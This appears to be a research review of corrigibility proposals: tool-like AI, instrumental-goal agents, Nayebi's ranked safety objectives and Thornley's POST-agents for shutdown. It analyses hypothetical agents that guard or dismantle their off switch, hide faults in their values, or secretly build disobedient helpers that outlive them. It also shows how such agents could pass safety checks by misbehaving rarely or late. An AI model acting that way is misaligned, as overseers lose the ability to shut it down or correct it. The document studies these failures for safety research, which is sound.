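A companion essay, *What is a Tool?*, starts with how people plan. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas may decide to take the motorway south, leave it near Bakersfield and cross the Mojave Desert, without yet knowing where to stop for petrol. The plan has gaps, which the driver expects to fill later. This works because the gaps are modular, meaning the driver can fill each one without changing much else in the plan. The choice of petrol station, for example, has little effect on the best way out of San Francisco.

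Many plans contain similar subproblems. People who put up shelves, mend radios or build sheds all have to turn screws, and a screwdriver makes that easy. To be useful in so many settings, it must not interfere with the rest of each plan. A screwdriver that sprays flames from its back end still turns screws, but nobody could safely use it in a wooden building. Wentworth and Lorell also imagine one that switches the lights on and off, makes the nearest grass grow twice as fast and posts pictures of the user's hand on Instagram. It is less dangerous, but a builder would have to plan around these side effects.

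Almost every job is easier if the user can see what is happening and adjust, so visibility and correction are implicit requirements of almost every subproblem, even though Wentworth and Lorell don't include them in the definition of a tool. A drill that gives no sign when resistance suddenly increases is a bad drill because it will strip screws and crack wood.

One reader thought that an AI can be corrigible without being tool-like. People may want a corrigible AI to do something sweeping and unique, with many side effects, that requires deep reasoning about their wishes. Harms's agent does this when it builds a chip factory on Prince's orders. Another reader would allow side effects as long as the operators know about them and approve. The AI would list the predictable effects of its plan, and the operators could veto a factory that would boil the oceans. This fits large projects better,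 but the AI may communicate with its operators only in ways they have approved. The reader could not explain how operators would approve the first of these ways, except by having designers build some in.

### Narrow effects and unlimited thinking

Tool-ness limits what a system may do outside its task. Wentworth and Lorell went through Kulveit's list of principles and concluded that tool-ness probably doesn't imply his penalty on computation, except where the computation itself has side effects. A system can spend a week calculating the best way to cut a plank and still be a good tool, but not if it takes over the neighbours' computers to finish sooner.

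Wentworth and Lorell also see nothing wrong with a tool solving its subproblem extremely well, unless doing so disturbs other parts of the plan or makes the work harder to see and correct. Yudkowsky's mild optimization would also limit the search for a solution, in case it finds a harmful plan that the designers' definition of a side effect doesn't cover.

Wentworth and Lorell consider myopia a core part of tool-ness, since a system with a long-range goal beyond its task isn't a tool. They also think something has probably gone wrong if a tool starts to reason about whether it is in a simulation. They disagree slightly about a tool's internal design. Lorell leans towards requiring separate internal parts that exchange messages people can read, and Wentworth leans against this requirement.

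A screwdriver doesn't need a model of its user's plans, because its designers have already worked out what would disrupt those plans. A general-purpose system will face tasks its designers didn't foresee. To avoid disrupting the rest of a user's plan, it needs some model of what people typically plan, so even a narrow task may require some reasoning about people.

### Why a tool can't "solve alignment"

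The user of this kind of corrigible system has to decide what they want, find out what stands in the way and break off useful subproblems. Wentworth and Lorell call a request such as "figure out what I should want, and then do that" a type error, which in programming means giving a procedure the wrong kind of input. A request to "solve alignment" fails for the same reason. Someone confused about a problem can't say where one piece of it ends or recognise when the work needs correcting.

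The user doesn't need a mathematical specification. They can keep a confused question as their own main problem and give the system parts of it. For example, an alignment researcher could ask the system to prove a theorem or to find the part of a neural network that responds to shutdown commands. But the researcher still has to work out which parts would together answer the question. The comparison with tools helps explain Wentworth's earlier argument that the people who hand alignment research to AI would become the bottleneck.

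This offers a way around the argument that a corrigible agent must reason about alignment, because the user does that reasoning instead. It works less well when the system has to create a subagent. An order to build a digging machine that stops on command is a clear subproblem if the user can say what stopping safely means. But if the user can't say what would make a more capable helper correctable, an order to build a corrigible one is confused in the same way as an order to solve alignment. A tool in this sense could therefore build only helpers whose good behaviour its user already knows how to describe. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss such orders, though they say that a tool shouldn't make copies of itself outside its task.

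### The cake and the restaurant

A second proposal begins in a footnote to the 2024 essay. When people say their goal is to buy yoghurt, they leave out conditions such as not spending all their savings and not dying on the way. These conditions are implied because buying yoghurt is only a small part of their lives. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell's later essay, builds an account of corrigibility on this observation. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else.

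A hypothetical baker cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker loses nothing. But the baker has no cocoa powder and has to go out for some. If the oven melts during the trip, or the baker smashes the eggs rushing to the shop, there will be no cake. Unlike the terminal goal of baking the cake, the instrumental goal of getting cocoa therefore carries an implicit constraint not to make the other steps much harder.

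Now imagine a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, making it becomes an instrumental goal. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he or she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that future dishes might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so after using some eggs, the chef has to put the rest where the others will expect them or say where they are. The constraints now include being predictable and keeping others informed, which Wentworth and Lorell note sounds a lot like corrigibility.

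Suppose that the cake is worth 10 to the restaurant if the chef uses the last of the vanilla and 9 otherwise. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody will order custard tomorrow, which needs vanilla and is worth 5. A chef with no goal beyond the cake uses the vanilla. For a chef who cares about the restaurant, using it is worth only

$$10-0.4\times 5=8,$$

so the chef saves it.

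The same calculation applies to the two helpers from the 2015 problem. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the machines will have to stop for another job worth 5, the helper that ignores the button is worth 8 and the obedient one is worth 9. The agent now has a reason to build the obedient helper, but only because it cares about the other job.

### Dropping the terminal goal

Very different goals often require the same resources, which is called instrumental convergence. People usually cite it to argue that AI systems might seize power. In the restaurant, almost every dish requires clean plates, empty counter space and money. A chef whose terminal goal is to make the cake might grab all the plates at the start, but one who makes it as an instrumental goal keeps plates available for colleagues, and wipes down a counter for them if well placed to do so.

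So far, the chef has a reason to consider only colleagues who serve the same restaurant, and may have none to avoid harming, say, a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that instrumental convergence could extend this consideration to everybody. If most kitchen tasks share only a need for plates, counter space and money, a chef who leaves these available will seldom obstruct anyone, whatever that person wants. An AI could try to do the same with the resources that most goals outside the kitchen require.

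They then ask whether the agent needs a terminal goal at all. A general-purpose agent must be able to handle instrumental goals anyway, so designers could try giving it only instrumental goals, with the constraints that come with them. Such an agent would stay out of other agents' way, behave predictably and let them ask about its behaviour. Because all of these properties would come from one concept, Wentworth and Lorell expect that the agent might also gain desirable properties that nobody had thought to request.

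It is unclear what such an agent would be working towards. One reader drew each goal as a point with an arrow to the goal it serves, and concluded that without a terminal goal the arrows must run in circles, with the agent doing A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. The comparison with tools suggests a simpler answer, that the agent's work serves somebody else's plan, but the agent in the 2025 proposal doesn't necessarily have a user.

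### Harms's objections

Harms agreed that parts of an agent that resemble agents themselves will tend to be corrigible to the whole. An agent that seeks money for some purpose has to be able to stop when seeking it begins to harm that purpose. But he pointed out that the chefs already share a goal. Two agents who know that they want the same thing have a reason to coordinate and make their actions clear to each other, and he didn't think explaining this required the idea of instrumental goals. He also asked why the restaurant had no owner, since it would be natural for someone to direct the chefs.

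Harms thinks the crux is whether people can build an AI that still behaves like a limb once it is vastly more powerful than whoever supervises it. An agent naturally wants obedient limbs, but this doesn't show how to build an AI that stays obedient. A paperclip maximiser wants its cranes to obey it, and would rather they kept going if its operators told them to stop. Subagents being good tools for their creator therefore helps with the 2015 requirement only if the creator is itself a tool of the people in charge.

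Harms also predicted that an agent without a terminal goal would be relatively easy to build and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals. He expected that as it got better at its work, it would also learn to guard resources such as matter and energy from people.

### The constraints

Wentworth replied that Harms was thinking about subagents when the proposal was about subgoals. He pictures the terminal goal as an optimization problem, and each instrumental goal as a smaller problem with constraints that prevent its solution from interfering with the others. He gave no formula, but it could look like this:

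$$\max_x f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_j(x)\ge V_j(x_0)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every other subgoal }j.$$

Here $f(x)$ is how well action $x$ achieves the current subgoal, $V_j(x)$ is how achievable subgoal $j$ remains afterwards, $x_0$ is doing nothing, and $\varepsilon$ is how much interference the agent may cause.

Wentworth hopes that roughly the same constraints will appear for many terminal goals. Designers could then keep the constraints and drop the terminal goal. The agent would fill the universe with robots only if it could typically do so without obstructing other projects. It might still build many robots, but it would make them easy for others to use.

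In the discussion below *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Harms said this was very different from what he had first understood, and described two ways to build a paperclip factory without damaging the larger aim. The builder can check every action against the aim, or take only local and reversible actions. The second way doesn't require a terminal goal, and it saves effort when many jobs run at once. Ten jobs with five options each give almost ten million combinations to check against the aim, but only 50 options to check against fixed constraints.

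Harms still expected the constraints to be either brittle or crippling, since a rule that actions must be reversible is likely to leave room for clever evasion or to forbid ordinary work. A corrigible agent in Harms's sense can ask its principal when an action seems unusually hard to reverse, but he guessed that an agent without a principal would end up paralysed because it would have nobody to ask. He thought the idea would be more useful for generating rules of thumb for corrigible agents, or examples to train them on.

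Another reader proposed using prices instead of hard constraints. An AI that can't plan every robot's movements together could simulate a market, with prices for iron ore, an hour of a robot's time or permission to pollute. Being corrigible would then mean respecting a system of virtual property rights. Wentworth welcomed this version and said he had used hard constraints mainly to illustrate the idea. Agents with different goals should converge on how to divide up the property rights.

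A different reader raised a case that prices handle better than strict rules do. A head chef closes the restaurant for a renovation, and the other chefs can't cook or earn money until it reopens. A strict rule against obstructing their work would forbid the renovation, while a price on the lost weeks would allow it if the renovation was worth enough. But prices also let the agent override people whenever its own project is worth more. The agent would treat the operators' wish to stop it as one more claim with a price, unless the designers gave that wish special weight. So the original shutdown problem returns, and neither prices nor constraints settle it without a principal.

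### Opponents and cockroaches

One reader argued that the proposal breaks down in law enforcement and war, where people's goals conflict directly. The police, for example, can't arrest a burglar without making burglary harder. A second reader thought the proposal could still be very useful, because alignment research has few opponents and an AI of this kind could safely work on long and confusing problems. The 2024 essay casts doubt on this use, because a user can't hand a confused problem to a tool.

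In a related objection, a commenter argued that once one agent becomes much stronger than everybody else, other agents' goals can no longer constrain it. This looks fatal if the constraints exist only because breaking them would provoke damaging resistance. But Wentworth and Lorell seem to have in mind an agent that observes the constraints as part of every goal it has. Becoming stronger wouldn't remove those constraints, but if training had instilled them imperfectly, the agent would have fewer practical reasons to maintain them.

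Convergence may also leave out the needs of particular beings. One reader described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The friends thought they were disturbing nobody, but the reader worried about the squirrels and pigeons. A second reader remarked that the chefs' constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Most goals require energy and space, but only some require air that people can breathe. An AI that protected only the most widely useful resources could therefore do just as little to keep the world liveable for people. The second reader still thought that the proposal might let designers describe the AI's goal much less precisely than they would need to without it.

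### What a formal version would have to define

The formula above leaves its hardest parts undefined: which subgoals count, how to measure whether each remains achievable, what doing nothing means and how much interference to allow. It also leaves out constraints for keeping other agents informed, which designers would need to add. Wentworth and Lorell regard it as an open problem which patterns in the world people pick out as subproblems, and what people recognise as visible and correctable. They also don't know whether these properties are enough to make something a tool.

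Wentworth and Lorell have some informal evidence that people divide up tasks similarly. People can usually tell what a strange object is for after seeing it used once or a few times, which would be surprising if they didn't already share an idea of the possible jobs. But *What is a Tool?* points out that tools also change the jobs, since a person with a screwdriver makes more plans that involve screws. A very capable AI could change people's plans far more, and so change the standard for judging whether it is a good tool. One reader became more pessimistic after repeatedly splitting personal goals into smaller ones and finding that the pieces didn't seem natural, but on reflection considered this weak evidence.

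For the mathematical work, Wentworth and Lorell propose choosing a class of optimization problems and a way of dividing them, then writing out the constraints that each part needs. Researchers would repeat this for other classes, look for a common pattern and try to show that it is the only right one. For an experiment, they suggest training a system to achieve large goals by working with many copies of itself or with other systems. Harms's point about the chefs applies here too, because copies that share a goal may learn to help only each other. Adding agents with unrelated goals would make the test more demanding, since it would show whether the system leaves them room to work when it gains nothing by doing so.

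Some of the mathematics already existed. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an agent an extra reward for preserving its ability to do tasks it may receive later. This would give the chef a reason to save vanilla for tomorrow's custard, but not to tell anyone where the eggs are. Designers don't have to define side effects separately, because the definition follows from the possible future tasks. The method also avoids giving the agent a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause, whereas a simple preference for the initial state would lead it to block the neighbours' road. The work left open how to extend this result about interference to environments that involve chance, and how to choose the range of future tasks, perhaps by learning it from human feedback.

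Formal work on corrigibility in 2025 took other approaches. *Corrigibility Transformation* rewards an agent for accepting updates, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* separates safety from the performance reward and gives safety priority. Neither method depends on whether different goals lead to the same constraints, so their results don't show whether Wentworth and Lorell are right about that.

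## Two formal designs for agents that accept shutdown

Wentworth and Lorell hope that a single concept will produce everything people want from a corrigible agent. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, writes each property down as a separate objective and gives the safety objectives priority over the task. Elliott Thornley leaves the agent's goals almost entirely open and changes only how it compares futures of different lengths. Nayebi and Thornley both prove theorems about how their agents behave, but neither proves that an agent would build an obedient helper even if a disobedient one did the job better.

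### Five objectives with ranked weights

The basic model in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is a one-round game between an agent and a human overseer, each of whom sees part of the situation. The agent may first send a message. It then disables its off switch and acts, proposes the action and waits, or shuts itself off. If it waits, the overseer either approves the action or switches the agent off. The model scores the round on five objectives.

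| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the switch works as it was, and less the more it changes that chance |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything in the message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0 for no side effects, down to −1 |
| Task | Between −$B$ and $B$ |

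The agent multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. The weights, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, fall in the order of the table.

Weights can create a ranking, as an example with two objectives shows. Suppose the task reward lies between 0 and 1, and any breach of deference lowers the unweighted deference score by at least 0.1. A breach can raise the task reward by at most 1, so ranking deference above the task requires a weight $w$ on deference such that $0.1w>1$, or $w>10$.

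| | Task reward | Deference | Total at weight 5 | Total at weight 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and lose the whole reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breach and gain the whole reward | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If the task reward could reach 1,000, the weight would have to exceed 10,000, and if the reward had no limit, no weight would be enough. The method also depends on breaches being certain. A plan with a 1 per cent risk of a breach carries an average penalty of only $0.001w$, so an agent with weight 11 would accept the risk for any gain above 0.011. In Nayebi's model this can't happen with deference, because the agent itself decides whether to wait.

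With all five objectives, the weights have to satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty that any side effect can incur. If $B$ is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, then weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough.

### Attainable utility preservation

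The low-impact objective builds on attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020. Designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task. The agent receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as much as losses, so the method discourages an agent from breaking things and from gathering power it doesn't need.

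Nayebi adapts the method to an agent that can't see the whole situation and has to rely on its beliefs. With $k$ auxiliary scores $u_i$, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|E_{\text{nothing}}[u_i]-E_{\text{action}}[u_i]\big|.$$

Suppose a digging machine has three auxiliary scores, for a working switch, a power supply and an open road. If digging a trench would reduce the chance that the road stays open from 0.9 to 0.6 and leave the other two scores unchanged, the penalty is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1.

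An earlier version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* compared the agent's action with doing nothing, and assumed that the world would stay the same if the agent did nothing. That would give the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people were making. The 2026 version compares the action with what would have happened without it.

Small risks are harder to handle. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of blocking the road, the penalty is tiny and the task may outweigh it. Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up to a fixed minimum, or ignoring penalties below a threshold. Rounding up would make the agent abandon its task to avoid the slightest side effect, since low impact outranks the task. A threshold avoids this but lets the agent cause any number of small side effects.

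Nayebi also proposes an auxiliary score for keeping the agent's own values unchanged, so that the agent won't rewrite them or get people to rewrite them. This seems to work against correction. If the agent finds a fault in its values and expects people to fix it as soon as they hear, it would be penalized for reporting the fault but not for staying silent. The truthfulness objective doesn't prevent this silence, because an empty message contains nothing false. Harms's agent, by contrast, would tell its principal about the fault.

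### What the agent does in one round

Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, says only true things and avoids side effects. Within those limits, it pursues the task. The proof shows that replacing any forbidden choice with a permitted one raises the agent's total weighted score. With the example weights, waiting instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to 1, which adds 68 to the total. Even if every other score became as bad as possible, the total would fall by at most 67 (44 for truthfulness, 21 for impact and 2 for the task).

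The agent can wait without knowing why the overseer might want to stop it, because waiting scores well whatever the overseer thinks. But it needs a model of the overseer to choose its message. In the proof, it picks the truthful, low-impact message with the highest expected task reward, given how the overseer is likely to respond. Suppose the action is worth 1 to the task and shutdown is worth 0. If a short report gets approval 90 per cent of the time and a fuller one 60 per cent, the agent sends the short one. Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to block true statements that mislead people into irreversible decisions, so the protection depends on whether the auxiliary goals cover those decisions.

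The overseer also has to approve every action, which takes a lot of human attention and helps only if the overseer is careful. Nayebi gives an example in which running the agent is worth −2 and shutting it down is worth −1. An overseer who approves everything gets −2 even from a perfectly corrigible agent. The expected task reward is never negative if the overseer always switches the agent off when that is better and an immediate shutdown would do no harm on average.

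### Errors in learning and planning

A real agent would have to learn the objectives from data and would plan imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned total for any possible course of the game, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. Nayebi proves that

$$P(\text{failure})\le\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big).$$

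The agent fails if it acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or causes a side effect. $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the margins by which waiting, telling the truth and avoiding side effects beat the alternatives. In the example they are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the first bracket is about 11. A combined error of 0.001 could then produce a failure in about 1.1 per cent of rounds.

That is very little error for totals that can range from −101 to 57. Larger weights widen the margins, but they also magnify any mistake in the score they multiply. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, a kind of average, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst error anywhere. Ordinary testing can't establish that limit, because it covers only the situations someone thought to try.

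### Agents that create agents

Nayebi extends the model to many rounds and gives the agent a command for creating helper agents. Corrigibility now requires every helper to meet the same conditions. This holds by definition because the command copies all five objectives into each helper. The agent therefore never has to choose, as in the 2015 problem, between a helper that obeys the shutdown button and one that yields more. It also doesn't have to judge whether a helper would accept correction, though the helper inherits any mistake in what the agent has learned.

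An agent could still create a helper without using the command. Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include writing, so the agent could write a program and leave it on a computer where somebody else will run it. Only the low-impact objective would then discourage the agent from writing a program that ignores the switch.

The guarantee for many rounds holds only for very short-sighted agents. A breach now might bring rewards later, so each margin has to exceed everything the agent could gain in later rounds. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the condition is

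$$\Delta_j>\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

The margin for low impact is at most $\alpha_4$. Since $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the four safety weights, the bracket is larger than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1. This requires $\gamma$ to be below 1/9, so the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. With the example weights, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.0005. The appendix to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a looser limit of 1/3 at best, and suggests capping rewards for agents that look further ahead.

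If learning and planning are perfect, such an agent never fails, however many rounds it plays. Otherwise the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it contains the sum $1+1/\gamma+1/\gamma^2+\dots$, which has one term per round. For five rounds at $\gamma$ = 0.05, the sum is 168,421.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits no failures in $T$ rounds, the chance that the meter ever passes a level $\lambda$ is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/2T}$. For ten rounds and a level of 0.5, this bound is 99 per cent, so the result rules out very little.

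Another theorem, which motivates the whole design, holds that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements of 2015 in every environment where the agent can replace its reward with a much larger one. Nayebi argues that separate objectives with ranked weights avoid this problem. But their weighted total is also a single number, and the theorem for many rounds assumes that this number never rises above its normal maximum, which excludes cases where the agent could switch to a much larger reward.

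### Checking an agent that someone has modified

An attacker might overwrite the agent's objectives, so Nayebi asks whether people could check the modified agent. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions. In the proof, he imagines an agent that breaks them only if a certain computer program eventually stops running. A checker that worked for every agent and environment could therefore predict whether any program will stop, which mathematicians have long known to be impossible.

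People can still check particular agents, and they can check any agent for a limited number of steps by simulating it many times. Nayebi shows that they can do this without seeing private data or the agent's internal workings. However, an agent that waits to misbehave until after the last simulated step would pass. An agent that misbehaves only occasionally might also pass, since the procedure in the proof declares an agent safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter.

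The largest remaining task is to measure the objectives. The agent has to recognise whether the switch works, whether its statements are true and what its actions would change. For language models, the earlier version suggested measuring deference by how likely the model is to stop producing text, truthfulness by its accuracy on factual questions, and impact by changes in its internal representations. The measure of deference looks especially weak, because stopping a sentence is quite different from asking before acting. The earlier version called the framework implementable, but the 2026 version says it isn't ready to use with current language models and leaves the learning of the objectives to future work.

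### Preferences only between futures of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a third line of defence, for agents that developers have failed both to align and to make averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks both failures are quite possible because alignment and aversion to resisting shutdown both depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that delays its shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that delays it by satisfying the user is not. An agent has to know a good deal about people to tell the difference. Thornley looks for a simpler condition that doesn't refer to people.

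He calls a possible life of the agent, up to the moment it shuts down, a trajectory. The condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Preference here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

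Suppose a paperclip maker can run for four hours and make 400 paperclips, or run for eight hours and make either 1,000 or 2,000. A POST-agent always takes 2,000 over 1,000, but it chooses at random between the four-hour run and either of the eight-hour runs. No single set of scores can describe these preferences, because the four-hour run would have to score the same as both eight-hour runs, which must score differently from each other. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley's earlier theorem about agents that try to control their shutdown button assumed complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to POST-agents. Utility indifference has to keep the utilities of shutdown and continued operation exactly equal, whereas a POST-agent still chooses at random between the short and long runs even if the long run becomes a thousand times more productive.

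Others could exploit the gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent might swap its 2,000-paperclip run for the short run, then swap that for the 1,000-paperclip run, and end up worse off. To prevent this, it might fill in the missing preferences and start to care when it shuts down. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but his answer only requires that it be possible.

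### Shutdown when the odds can change

An agent in the real world seldom chooses exactly when it will shut down, but it can change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+. Let $v_l(X)$ be the expected utility of option $X$ if the agent's life turns out to have length $l$. When two options leave the same finite set of lengths $L$ possible, the agent chooses the one with the larger sum

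$$S(X)=\sum_{l\in L}v_l(X).$$

This is like expected utility without the probability of each length. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

For example, suppose guarding the switch costs the paperclip maker 10 paperclips and makes a shutdown at noon much less likely.

| | Leave the switch alone | Guard the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it stops at noon | 400 | 390 |
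| Paperclips if it runs until evening | 1,000 | 990 |
| Chance of a stop at noon | 90% | 10% |
| Expected paperclips | 460 | 930 |
| Sum under Neutrality+ | 1,400 | 1,380 |

Unlike an ordinary maximiser, which tries to keep its shutdown switch from being pressed, the POST-agent leaves the switch alone. It doesn't need to understand what resistance is or why people might want to stop it. It only has to predict what it would achieve for each length of life, and to do that it must recognise what counts as its own shutdown.

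The rule removes the agent's reason to give anything up to delay shutdown, but it doesn't protect the switch. If dismantling the switch yielded wire for 20 extra paperclips, the sum would be 1,440 and the agent would dismantle the switch. Agents under Hudson's corrigibility transformation have the same weakness. Neutrality+ also doesn't cover options that make some length of life strictly impossible, so the argument works best if real actions never reduce the chance of an early or late shutdown to zero.

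### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that makes the same best choice every time. To get random choices between lengths, developers use a reward with a discount for repetition. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe how it works on small grids where an agent collects coins before its time runs out. A button on the grid gives it more time. The agent goes through equivalent grids repeatedly but can't remember or observe which lengths it chose before. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

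$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen the present length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. In the fifth run, its reward for coins is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could keep switching to the length it had used less, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length half the time. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage longer runs would otherwise have.

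The researchers measure two things. Neutrality is the randomness of the agent's choice between lengths, which they calculate as

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2P(l).$$

With two lengths, the first measure is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The best policy for this reward provably has the highest possible score on both measures.

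In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on simple agents, which learned to be useful and neutral. Each agent trained on a single grid, so the results did not show whether the behaviour would carry over to new grids. Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning methods and tested them on 200 grids with unfamiliar layouts. Agents trained with the two methods scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. A steady 78–22 split between two lengths would score 0.76 for neutrality, so the agents' choices were still fairly uneven.

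They were also 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents that earned points for coins. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from learning the training grids too closely. The comparison counts only the coins available for the length each agent chose, so the neutral agents didn't necessarily collect more coins overall.

In another test, a language model read descriptions of similar grids and picked one of five courses of action. After training, it scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. But the prompt put the model in control of a game character, so the result concerns how long that character keeps playing and may not carry over to the model's own shutdown.

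### The price of neutrality

One grid has a coin worth 2 that the agent can reach in the normal time and a coin worth 4 that it can reach only by pressing the button. A perfectly neutral and useful agent presses the button half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent always presses it and gets 4. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. If the longer run were worth 1,000 and the shorter one 1, the neutral agent would average about 500.

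Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail. That person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would prefer longer runs, and they want to prevent that preference.

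Under Neutrality+, an agent whose options all leave the same run lengths possible doesn't choose between them at random. Its usefulness suffers instead from poor upkeep. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot has little reason to spend ten minutes recharging, because the main benefit is a longer run. Designers could count only deliberate shutdowns by people, but the robot would then have to tell these apart from accidents.

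Thorstad also questions whether developers need to accept the tax. Thornley's earlier theorem assumes that an agent cares about the results of tampering with its button but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad thinks a request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it has defied the request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley designed POST for agents that may lack this respect, so the dispute is largely about how likely developers are to build such agents.

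### Helpers that outlive the agent

Thornley leaves subagents out of his proposal and cites Hudson's reasons for treating shutdown separately. The omission matters because a POST-agent may care what happens after it stops. Suppose the paperclip-making agent can give up 20 paperclips to build a helper. If the agent stops at noon, the helper ignores all commands and makes another 600 paperclips by evening. If the agent keeps running, the helper adds nothing.

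| | No helper | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if the agent stops at noon | 400 | 980 |
| Paperclips if it runs until evening | 1,000 | 980 |
| Sum under Neutrality+ | 1,400 | 1,960 |

The agent builds the helper, even though it would never give anything up to delay its own shutdown. It does so only if its preferences count paperclips made after it stops, and POST doesn't specify whether they do. The agent might also copy itself to another computer, and the designers would then have to decide whether it counts as shut down when the original stops.

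A defender of the proposal can reply that such an agent would be easy to catch. It won't give anything up to avoid its own shutdown, so avoiding shutdown gives it no reason to build the helper in secret. Creating a capable helper would probably also involve a training process that people could notice, and the agent would have trouble getting the helper to do what it wanted. But the agent may still have reason to protect the helper through secrecy. If people would destroy the helper on finding it, hiding it saves 600 paperclips in the case where the agent stops at noon, and that gain counts in full under Neutrality+.

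Developers could train the agent not to create such helpers, which is a narrower aim than preventing every form of resistance to shutdown. They would first have to decide which actions count as creating one.
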